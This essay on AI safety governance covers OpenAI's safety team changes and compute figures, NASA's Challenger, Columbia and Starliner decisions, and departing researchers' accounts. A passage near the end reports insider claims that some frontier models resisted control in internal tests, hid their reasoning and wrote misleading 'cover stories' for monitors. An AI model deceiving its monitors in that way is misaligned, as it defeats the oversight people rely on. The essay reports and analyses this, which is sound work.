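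In October 2024 OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team as Miles Brundage left. Some of the work went to the company's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, according to Fortune (2024), but Brundage did not specify where the other staff would go. Rosie Campbell, a former member of the team, testified in 2026 that the company had become "more like a product-focused organization" during her time there, NeuronFeed reported.

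Another team, Mission Alignment, lasted until February 2026. It was apparently the successor to Superalignment, according to Gizmodo. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and resigned in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left that summer, as did the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar.

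Heidecke's exit followed a merger of safety and research. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

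The dispute over whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team later that month is partly about wording, since both sides agree that separate leaders now handle separate dangers. According to Constantin, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the leads for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Jain, whom the spokesperson called head of safety. The spokesperson did not mention an overall head of preparedness, a post the company had in 2024. No one appears to have lost their job.

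Merging safety teams with research can help safety staff. Glaese was already head of alignment, so OpenAI's safety teams got a manager who knew the subject. People who work inside research may see a model earlier, and a manager who runs both can move chips to safety without negotiating with another department. But that manager has to meet research goals with the same chips. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines offer the head of safety a veto over training runs. If Jain still reports to Glaese, she would be using that veto against work her own manager is responsible for, after tests whose budget that manager helps to set.

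Merging safety teams into several research groups also makes cuts harder to see, because the safety researchers no longer have a single budget that anyone can compare with last year's. When OpenAI gave its Superalignment team less compute than it had publicly promised, the team's members could compare what they received with that promise.

### What the figures measure

The public numbers on OpenAI's safety resources mix promises, estimates and running costs.

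| Figure | What it counts | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, pledged to controlling superintelligent AI | OpenAI's announcement |
| 1–2% | Compute the Superalignment team received | The New Yorker, as summarised by daily.dev |
| About 25 people | Superalignment staff left in May 2024 | Kahn's report |
| About 16 people | Staff working on AGI safety in August 2024 | Kokotajlo's estimate, in Fortune |
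| About 200 people | Everyone working on safety in 2026 | Zico Kolter's testimony |
| Roughly 20% | Extra compute for monitoring, as a share of the inference it covers | OpenAI's estimate, August 2026 |

Kokotajlo counted specialists in long-term risks, while Kolter's figure presumably includes people who work on everyday misuse of ChatGPT, so the headcounts do not show that OpenAI's safety staff grew twelvefold in two years. To calculate safety staff's share, we would also need a comparable count of the people building models.

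The two 20% figures are unrelated. The August 2026 figure is for the monitoring that OpenAI expanded after the Hugging Face hack. It gives the compute used for monitoring as a percentage of the monitored inference compute, which is what the monitored models use when they run. Monitoring would add 10% to a company's total compute if monitored inference made up half of that total, and 2% if it made up a tenth. OpenAI has not published the proportion, and none of the monitoring compute is used for evaluations before a launch.

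Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI will not bill customers for the monitoring, so the company bears the cost and has a reason to scale back the monitoring when money is short.

OpenAI also gave safety work priority that August, when usable compute was scarce. It had paused many internal uses of its Astra model until it could move them to more secure systems, and it wrote that it was moving safety and alignment work first. Early access can help a testing team more than a larger budget it can't yet spend, but management granted this priority and could withdraw it.

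### Every department wants more

The refusals of Superalignment's requests for chips don't by themselves show that OpenAI treated safety worse than its other work. A research director could object that every department says it is short of resources. Researchers across OpenAI compete for the same chips, and Kahn's sources did not compare Superalignment's refused requests with those of other teams.

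When a product team has too few engineers, the product is late and management notices. Management gets no such early signal when a safety team has too few testers, because the team finds fewer problems and the launch goes ahead on time. In the short run, the cut looks like efficiency. The harm may appear months later and fall mostly on people outside the company.

A safety team need not get everything it asks for. For each request, it could be required to name the test the money would fund, the danger it would check for and the cost. Requests that management refused would go on a list for the board's safety committee. The committee would find it harder to ignore six unrun tests for a model due out on Friday than a vague complaint about being stretched. It would need someone with time to read the list, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee may not have such a person.

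### Making missing tests delay the launch

A rule that missing evidence means no release would change management's incentives. Suppose that, in the earlier example, running the six remaining tests at once would cost $2 million, and each week of delay costs $10 million in sales. If the launch goes ahead regardless, management saves $2 million by leaving the tests unfunded. If the launch has to wait for them, management would pay the $2 million to avoid losing three weeks and $30 million. The safety team no longer has to win an argument about its budget. (Some tests can't be hurried this way, because they need the same few experts.)

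Safety cases rest on a similar idea. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes them as defensible arguments, and one with six tests missing would have an obvious gap. Even supporters think the method needs more work, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses what must happen before safety cases can substantially inform decisions. In its September 2026 guidelines for training runs, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star". It had already taken a similar approach in August, when it put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

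The easiest way for management to get around such a rule would be to shorten the list of required tests, as it can with the list of risks, so the list of tests needs protection too.

Ring-fenced budgets, which management can't spend on anything else, suit research better than launch tests. Launch tests should get whatever resources they need, which vary from model to model. Researchers studying future systems can't hold up a launch when they are short of resources, so a fixed share may be the only thing that protects their work. The commitment would have to be worded more tightly than in 2023. It would need to set a percentage of the compute the company actually uses each quarter, name the person who spends it, and require figures that someone outside management can check. Even then, a company could meet its quota by relabelling ordinary reliability work as safety.

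Setting launch dates only after the review would relieve the pressure on testers most directly, but it is the hardest remedy to apply strictly, because a company needs some idea of the date to reserve computing capacity and prepare customers. A minimum testing period would be more practical. It would start when testers receive the version the company intends to release, and the company would not announce a launch date until the period ended. Any extension could require the consent of the board's committee, to stop safety staff from stalling.

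A minimum testing period would be a greater burden now than a few years ago. In a memo that WIRED obtained in July 2026, Chen told staff that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had "come down greatly". A month of testing takes up a large part of a short cycle, so product managers would have a strong reason to call the next model a minor update that needs no full review. The GPT-4o version that OpenAI had to withdraw because it flattered users was an update of that kind.

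## Overruled engineers in the Challenger and Columbia decisions

Engineers found the problem with the space shuttle Challenger before its launch, whereas safety staff who lack time or computing power may never find one. The engineers spent the evening of 27 January 1986 arguing for a delay, and the next morning the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission took testimony from the main participants, so we know who objected, to whom and when, in far more detail than for any disputed release of an AI model.

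### The night before Challenger's launch

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, with rubber O-rings to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints. Morton Thiokol made the boosters for NASA, whose Marshall Space Flight Center ran the booster project. Since 1982 NASA had listed the O-rings as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a seal failed on an earlier flight, Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a constraint on further launches. He then waived it six times in a row. According to the Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, the senior officials who approved launches knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers.

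The forecast for the planned launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Cold rubber stiffens, so Thiokol's engineers feared that the rubber O-rings would be too slow to seal the booster joints at ignition. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared relying on a cold ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. On the coldest earlier launch, with the O-rings at 53°F, hot gas had blown past the first ring and blackened the grease around almost a third of one joint.

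Thiokol raised the problem in a call at 5:45 pm. Judson Lovingood, a Marshall manager, understood Thiokol to be recommending a delay, but his boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions that needed looking into and decided not to tell the officials above him.

A longer call began at 8:45 pm. Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Mulloy then asked for the view of Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, George Hardy, said Thiokol's recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection.

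At that point Thiokol had a veto in practice and only needed to repeat its answer to use it. But Mulloy disputed its reading of the data and complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 flights without one. He thought a 53°F limit might ground the shuttle until April.

Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing, using a sketch and photographs, until they felt nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his "management hat". Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision. They reasoned that rings with large cuts had still sealed in tests, and that the second ring would hold if the first was slow to seal. Boisjoly testified that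 no engineer had spoken in favour of launching and that nobody asked for his vote.

At about 11 pm Kilminster came back on the line and recommended a launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and no one replied. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept objecting in person after the call. NASA's managers told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity. Around 11:30 pm Mulloy and Reinartz phoned the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, about rough seas in the booster recovery area, but they did not mention the O-rings. Neither Aldrich nor the launch director, Gene Thomas, knew before the launch that Thiokol had objected. Thomas testified that if he had known, he would have waited until the temperature reached 53°F.

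The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied having told them to reconsider, and Mason said that NASA's remarks had made little difference to him. Both men had reputations to protect, but Hardy's promise partly supports their accounts, because it meant that Thiokol could have kept its refusal. The decision to refuse belonged to the company rather than to its engineers, and the company's managers reversed it. Boisjoly himself accepted that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer.

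### Proving that the seal would fail

Thiokol normally had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to launch. Lund testified that on the evening before the Challenger launch the roles had switched, and he and his colleagues were looking for proof that the motor would not work. They found none, and the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that they never could have, because five of the seals did hold the next day.

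The change in the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose both sides had agreed on a 10% chance of a fatal failure. A manager who needs proof of safety, say a risk below 1%, would cancel the launch, while one who needs proof of danger, say a risk above 50%, would approve it. The decision can therefore change even if nobody misreads the data or overrules anyone. Thiokol's engineers had lost the default that protects an uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model.

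The engineers also made their case badly. Their 53°F limit was the coldest temperature they had experience with, and they had not shown that the seals became dangerous just below it. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F, which made temperature look irrelevant. Boisjoly answered that the leak at 53°F had been much worse. McDonald thought NASA had reason to question the 53°F limit, but he could not see how it could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel.

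The full record of earlier flights was more persuasive than those two launches. The Rogers Commission counted them like this:

| O-ring temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with heat damage to the rings |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four flights below 65°F would be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 10,626, or about 1 in 300. This slightly overstates the strength of the pattern, because anyone choosing the 65°F cutoff has already seen the results. The table also doesn't show what would happen at 30°F, only that damage was more common on colder flights and 30°F was colder still.

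Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* describes the best-known criticism of the charts, the statistician Edward Tufte's argument that presenting all the O-ring data, including the flights without damage, might have changed the decision. Boisjoly and three co-authors rejected this in a 2002 article, objecting that Tufte had mixed air temperatures with ring temperatures and had expected the engineers to plot figures they did not have that night. Tufte is right that the undamaged flights were informative. But a company that gives its engineers a few hours to prepare should expect poor charts, and under the usual rule a poor chart would have been a reason to delay the launch.

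### Columbia's missing pictures

NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, on 1 February 2003. A case study by NASA (2011) describes how, 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. The impact left a hole in the wing for the rest of the 16-day mission. During re-entry, hot gas entered the wing through the hole, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

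Cameras had recorded the foam strike but did not show the damage. Spaceflight Now recounts that on the day after the launch Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, phoned Linda Ham, who chaired the team running the mission, to tell her about the strike. A group of engineers called the Debris Assessment Team began working out what damage the foam might have done.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing from the military's satellites or telescopes. Bob Page, who led the analysis of the launch film, asked Hale. A manager at the contractor that operated the shuttle asked Lambert Austin, a NASA manager in Houston. Rodney Rocha, a leader of the debris team, e-mailed his own engineering department to ask whether NASA could beg another agency for help.

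Hale and Austin each contacted the Defense Department about getting pictures without going through Ham. When she heard about it, she tried to find out who needed the pictures, asking several colleagues but not the debris team. None of those she asked knew of a formal requirement, and she had the request cancelled. Rocha's e-mail had gone up the engineering chain instead of the mission chain, so the shuttle's managers saw the pictures as something engineers would like to have rather than something the flight needed. Nobody had weighed the risk to the wing against the trouble of taking the pictures.

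The debris team then had to estimate the damage without seeing it. It used a program called Crater, whose designers had tested it on much smaller pieces of debris. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted this result because the program usually overestimated damage, but they had many doubts about their analysis. Ham's team received a summary that included few of these doubts and the conclusion that the strike posed no danger to the flight.

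The board recognised that, as in 1986, the burden of proof had been reversed and engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. They needed pictures to show that the damage was serious, but couldn't get them without first showing that it was. Ham had remarked during the flight that there was little anyone could do about damage. The board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had understood the problem early enough.

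### How damage becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan had already offered an explanation for Challenger that fits Columbia too. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she called it the "normalisation of deviance". It works in small steps:

1. A part behaves in a way that its designers had ruled out.
2. Engineers investigate, find some margin of safety and decide that the next flight can go ahead.
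3. The flight comes back safely, which seems to confirm their judgement.
4. The odd behaviour becomes expected, and only something worse than it now counts as a warning.

In Vaughan's account, nobody has to break a rule or knowingly gamble with lives, which contradicts the popular story that callous managers overrode brave engineers. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that the commission blamed poor communication and management there, and that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident ever since.

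Aldrich's testimony shows how accepting a problem as normal can stop people from reporting it. NASA required its projects to report every anomaly to his office, but the booster project had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it sent him no reports of it. NASA came to accept foam loss in the same way. The shuttle's original requirements did not allow debris to hit it, yet foam came off on most flights. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank as the piece that later hit Columbia struck a booster, and NASA kept flying.

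A run of successes is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each flight had a 1 in 50 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.98²⁴, or about 62%. Mulloy therefore could not tell from 24 launches whether the shuttle was safe or would kill a crew every few years.

### An authority without a schedule

The shuttle programme had safety staff throughout this period. In *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that these staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do the analysis. The programme they were supposed to check also paid for much of their work.

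The board therefore called for an independent technical authority. It would set the technical requirements, decide on every waiver, and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. Under this plan, Mulloy could not have waived the constraint he had imposed on his own project, as he did six times.

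NASA first gave the role to senior engineers who answered to the agency's chief engineer, each with a warrant for particular systems. It later spread the role through the engineering departments of its space centres. There are now separate authorities for engineering, safety and health. Their funding comes from outside the programmes they check, and they can take a disagreement up their own chain of command as far as the head of NASA.

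The arrangement makes technical staff independent of the programme manager, but the final decision stays with the administrator, who is also responsible for flying the shuttle on time.

### The flight that two officials voted against

NASA tested the new arrangement in June 2006, before shuttle mission STS-121. The concern was again foam, this time from the "ice-frost ramps" that covered brackets on the fuel tank. The chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, refused to concur when they signed the certificate of flight readiness. According to Spaceflight Now, STS-121 was to be the first shuttle flight with a system NASA formally classed as an unacceptable risk.

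NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006) reports that propulsion engineers from three NASA centres also called the risk unacceptable. They thought a catastrophe could easily happen over the life of the programme.

Administrator Mike Griffin decided to fly. Harwood (2006), in *Safety chief, top engineer discuss shuttle decision*, reports that Griffin disagreed with the hazard's classification. He had some technical grounds. According to Spaceflight Now, when NASA tested a redesigned ramp in a wind tunnel, a large chunk blew off, while the old design shed very little. Engineers believed the old ramps would not lose a piece heavier than 0.2 pounds, but they could not prove it or fully explain why.

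O'Connor and Scolese, who had objected because of the risk of losing the shuttle, accepted the decision. In a joint statement published by NASA (2006), they said they still wanted a redesign first but believed the crew could return safely. If foam damaged the shuttle, the astronauts could shelter on the International Space Station until another shuttle fetched them.

Discovery launched on 4 July and came home safely, but that is weak evidence of who was right. O'Connor told the Los Angeles Times, in *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch*, that he had voted no partly to make sure Griffin himself made the decision. In 1986 the launch director never heard about the engineers' objection, whereas twenty years later the head of the agency heard the dissent in full, rejected it and had to defend his choice in public. The technical authority therefore had a strong advisory right, with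 guaranteed access to the top, but no veto. Nobody knows whether Griffin would also have overruled the dissenters if they had said the crew would probably die.

### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner capsule carried its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the space station in June 2024. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward to dock. Wilmore flew it by hand while controllers recovered four of the thrusters. NASA spent about two months deciding whether the pair could return in Starliner, then brought it back empty. The astronauts came home the following March in a SpaceX capsule.

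The first outside assessment came from the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which advises NASA and Congress, and it was very favorable. In its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), the panel wrote that the technical authorities had an appropriate voice and that NASA had demanded proof that the return was safe, instead of making dissenters prove it unsafe. Panel members had sat in on some of the reviews.

NASA's own investigators interviewed 66 people and heard a different account. The Space Review's *We failed them* reports that some staff felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. People recalled yelling in meetings, and one compared opposing the majority to pushing a rock uphill. The panel had praised senior leaders for staying closely involved, but Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December 2025, told staff that those leaders had not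 been involved enough.

It was easier for Isaacman to criticise his predecessors than himself, but the investigators had finished their report before he took office. Their interviews are also better evidence of how free people felt to object than the panel's observations, since a formal review can look orderly to a visitor even when many participants have given up objecting. Both accounts describe the final decision as sound. NASA could reach it more easily because SpaceX's capsule was available, just as OpenAI's testers had an earlier GPT-4o to fall back on.

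No such alternative helped when NASA decided to put people on Starliner. Thrusters had failed on both earlier uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk without settling whether they could withstand the heat. The investigators traced this partly to a contract that had kept NASA at a distance from Boeing's design work, and partly to poor engineering at Boeing. They also blamed the culture of NASA's commercial crew programme, where people badly wanted two successful suppliers. Roberto (2026), a management scholar, highlighted a passage on how leaders at both organisations had communicated their willingness to accept risk, which divided the joint team. The launch date can't have helped either, since for 41 of the 60 months before the flight the programme believed it was within six months of launching.

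The panel's otherwise favourable report also found that NASA had waived the rule on how many failures the crew module's own thrusters must be able to survive, apparently without the test data to justify it. The panel could not tell how NASA had made that decision, so responsibility for the waiver was still unclear twenty-one years after the Columbia board asked for an independent authority over every waiver. One of those thrusters then failed during the empty capsule's return. That left a single thruster to control movement in that direction, and the investigators concluded that losing it would have killed a crew.

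SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) quotes Isaacman's promise not to fly another crew until NASA has understood and corrected the faults. Spaceflight Now (2026) reported that by June NASA had rewritten the programme's rules on who is responsible for what during a mission. Starliner is due to fly without a crew in January 2027, and Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) says the next flight with astronauts will be no earlier than 2028.

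### Outside the space programme

An AI developer could copy some of this with little effort. It can write down who has to prove what before any particular launch is in dispute, which is much easier than agreeing on it during a late-night call with a customer. It can also require that an objection reach the final decision-maker in the objector's own words. On the morning Challenger flew, Marshall's director, William Lucas, saw a signed fax in favour of launching and considered the matter settled. A company that gives its safety department a veto should also specify who holds it, because a head of safety under pressure can surrender it as quickly as Lund did.

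The engineering is harder to copy. NASA and Thiokol knew how an O-ring could fail and what would happen if it did, and they could take the boosters apart after a flight and measure the damage. AI testers often don't know how a new model might fail. Thiokol's rule of staying within the range of past experience would also stop nearly every frontier model, since developers build each one to do things the last one couldn't.

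AI companies also face a different source of pressure than Thiokol did. Thiokol was dealing with one customer, NASA, which also decided when to launch and could have granted a delay over the phone. An AI company sells to millions of customers and is under pressure to reach them before a competitor does. No one outside the company except a government can give its safety staff more time.

Finally, everyone at a shuttle review knew who would die if they were wrong. Amit Kshatriya, NASA's associate administrator, described Wilmore and Williams as like family, and astronauts have their own office to speak for them. Those who approve an AI model do not know the people its misuse might hurt. McDonald warned NASA's managers that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. A manager who approves a dangerous model has less reason to expect an inquiry, because investigators may never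 trace the harm back to the model.

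## What departing safety researchers said about their influence

Apart from the testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, outsiders know about the influence of AI developers' safety staff mainly from those who quit and explained why. No commission has questioned these staff as the Rogers Commission questioned Thiokol's engineers. Most of those who quit complained of too few resources, too little information, being overruled, or leaders they did not trust. Being overruled bears most directly on who can stop a model's training or release, but they gave hardly any examples of it.

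### Four people who left OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, explained his resignation on X in May 2024. The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* reproduces much of his explanation. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities for some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point". His team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes short of compute. He wanted the company to put far more of its effort into security, monitoring and preparing for the next models. He did not mention trying to block a release. According to Goldman, he ended by telling OpenAI's employees he was counting on them to change its culture, so he presumably thought those who stayed could still have some influence.

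Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI's governance team a month earlier because, in his words quoted by Gizmodo, he was "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". That is a prediction about how OpenAI's leaders will behave when the stakes are highest, so no past decision can confirm or refute it. He told Vox that he had joined with substantial hope and gradually lost trust in the leadership.

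The most useful account comes from William Saunders, who spent three years on OpenAI's alignment teams, because it covers an argument about who decides. His essay *Principles for the AGI Race* describes the discussions before OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework in 2023. The initial draft did not say whether the company would release a model it knew had reached the Critical level. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to deploy such a model. Saunders and several others argued that OpenAI should commit not to release High or Critical models unless it could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that commitment.

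The chief executive still made the decision. Saunders later wrote of his other attempts to change the company's course: "I proposed ideas to those in power, and felt like I was ignored." By the end he distrusted both the leadership and the old board, whose ability to govern he had doubted since the crisis of November 2023.

His account shows that safety staff without a veto could still win a strict rule, but it also suggests that such a rule may not last once they leave. Many or all of the people who had argued for the rule had left by the time he wrote, and OpenAI loosened it in 2025. Their absence may not have caused the change, but it left fewer people inside the company to oppose it.

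Miles Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board on whether the company was ready for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he said he was leaving in October 2024 because he wanted more freedom to publish and more independence from the industry, and because he had already told the executives and board what gaps he saw in the company's readiness. He considered some limits on publication reasonable and had helped write OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him. He also recommended OpenAI as a place to work.

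Brundage therefore had the access to directors that many safety staff lack, and he did not complain that anyone had ignored him. But he concluded that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI, and he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would dispute this. He did not say how much of his advice they had followed.

### Departures in 2025 and 2026

Steven Adler, who had led safety research for OpenAI's product launches, announced his exit in January 2025. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He blamed competition, saying that even if one developer wants to be careful, its rivals can cut corners to catch up. If he is right, a safety team could win every argument inside its own company without making the world much safer.

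The senior people who left OpenAI in the summer of 2026 said much less. Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, was leaving after nearly nine years. AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, says he did not give colleagues one specific reason. He planned to keep working on safe AI outside the major developers. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left without a public announcement, according to the Financial Times.

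Neither Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, nor Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, has publicly given a reason for leaving. A merger put Heidecke's teams under a research leader. According to Stan's report, critics of the merger thought it would leave safety staff with less power to delay or block a product, but Heidecke has not said that he agreed with them.

Fewer people have described their influence at other developers. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and published a letter about how hard it was, there and elsewhere, to let values govern actions. He did not describe any decision on which he had been overruled. The same month, a former xAI employee, speaking anonymously, told The Verge that the company's safety organisation was effectively dead. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind in 2024 for the British government's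 AI safety institute, apparently on good terms.

| Complaint or reason | Who gave it | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Too few resources | Leike | His team was sometimes short of compute |
| Too little information | Saunders | OpenAI hid its exit terms from current staff |
| Being overruled or ignored | Leike, Saunders | Leike disagreed with leaders about priorities; Saunders felt they ignored his proposals |
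| Distrust of leaders | Kokotajlo, Saunders | They doubted that OpenAI would act responsibly |
| Something else | Brundage, Adler, Sharma | Independence, competition between developers, and the difficulty of living by one's values |
| No specific public reason | Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal, Bakalar | |

None of these people has publicly described telling the chief executive not to launch a particular model and being overruled. That may be because it rarely happened, but most of those who spoke up were not in a position to see it. Leike's team did research on future systems, and Kokotajlo worked on governance. Heidecke, whose work included the tests for dangerous capabilities that OpenAI runs before a launch, would probably know more than any of them about whether management overrode a warning, but he has said nothing publicly.

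### The price of speaking

OpenAI's exit contracts also discouraged people from talking. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing employees had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. If they refused to sign, OpenAI could cancel their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, which for some was worth millions of dollars.

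Kokotajlo refused to sign, and Quartz reported that he gave up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI openly. Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He apologised for the clause and said he hadn't known about it. Business Insider reported on a second Vox story that cast doubt on his claim not to have known, citing leaked company documents that Altman had signed in April 2023. His signature shows he had the chance to know, although executives do sign documents they haven't read closely.

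OpenAI then announced that it was releasing former employees from these promises, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee.

Until then, a former employee's silence or praise was poor evidence that they had been content. The Chinese technology site IT之家 recounts that Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, called OpenAI's progress miraculous when he left. Outsiders can't tell whether he meant it, was being polite or was bound by a contract. The contracts also backfired at least once. Saunders had meant to leave quietly to avoid causing trouble for colleagues, but the terms destroyed his remaining trust.

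He also pointed out that, under the terms, OpenAI could have fired a Safety Advisory Group member who objected to a launch, then used the member's equity to extract a promise not to tell the public or the government. Saunders does not claim that this happened, but anyone deciding whether to object would have had to consider it.

The 2024 change makes the silence of the people who left in 2026 harder to interpret. They may have had no complaint, may still be bound by ordinary confidentiality rules, or may have had financial reasons to stay quiet. In June 2024, Saunders complained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that OpenAI had not clarified whether it might bar its critics from selling their equity, which would hurt them even if the company didn't cancel the equity.

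### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI. Four of those still worked there, and all four signed anonymously. They thought that financial incentives would lead companies to avoid effective oversight, and did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" could change this. They asked developers to commit to four things:

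- They would not forbid criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested money.
- They would give staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- They would support open criticism, as long as it protected trade secrets.
- They would not retaliate against someone who disclosed confidential information about a risk after other channels had failed.

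The signatories made the most visible progress on non-disparagement, though OpenAI had begun to retreat on the issue before they published. An anonymous channel is harder to design well. Saunders described a telephone line that reaches a single director, who can recognise the caller and has a reason to keep an embarrassing problem quiet. He preferred a channel that sends each concern to every director and an outside body at the same time. California has since required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which meets part of the signatories' request.

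Outsiders cannot easily check the habits that open criticism depends on, as the dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers in October 2026 showed. Companies have most reason to resist the request to protect people who disclose confidential information, because it would let an employee decide that the company's process had failed. Saunders suggested partly addressing this by giving the company 30 days to say how it would deal with a concern before the employee could go to a reporter.

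All four requests concern the ability to object. A company could grant all of them, listen carefully to its safety team and still release a model the team objected to.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of an organisation that is getting worse can leave (exit) or try to change it from within (voice), and that loyalty keeps them trying for longer. If voice stops working, exit becomes more likely, so the resignation of someone who first argued inside the company is some evidence that the arguing failed. Leike and Saunders fit this pattern, but Brundage only partly does.

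Researchers who leave are not a random sample of safety staff. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety staff feel ignored. If 40% of those people leave and only 10% of the others do, 16 of the 22 leavers (73%) will feel ignored, compared with 31% of the 78 who stay. Interviewing only the leavers would make the problem seem nearly twice as common as it was. Contracts that discourage criticism make it seem less common. If only four of the 16 dared to speak, the public would hear four complaints from a company where 40 people felt ignored.

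Safety researchers also have many other places to work. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor, joined Thinking Machines, the start-up that Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI. Sutskever founded his own company. A researcher whose managers had listened to every objection might still leave for a rival that offered more money or freedom, and might then have a commercial reason to criticise the old employer.

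Safety staff who stay can have influence that nobody outside hears about. A safety lead who persuades the chief executive to delay a launch by three weeks has no reason to resign, and confidentiality rules may prevent her from mentioning it. But staying doesn't prove that someone has influence. Hirschman discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War from inside the government. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official doubters. This let everyone feel that both sides had been heard, and it made the doubters' objections easy to predict and discount. A head of safety who objects to every launch could end up in the same position.

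Hirschman also argued that voice carries more weight when the person complaining might leave. When OpenAI paused some work on its Astra model in August 2026, Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more of the company's researchers would have left without the pause. This is an outsider's opinion, but if he is right, the researchers had some real authority without any formal right. That authority would last only while they were hard to replace and willing to leave. Once the most worried people have left, a threat by the rest is less convincing.

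### What people who stayed told Axios

The November 2026 report by Mills describes current employees of Anthropic and OpenAI who doubt that their companies' strongest models can be released safely, which partly addresses the problem of relying on people who have left. The sources said those models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Employees at several developers felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

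OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson also said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

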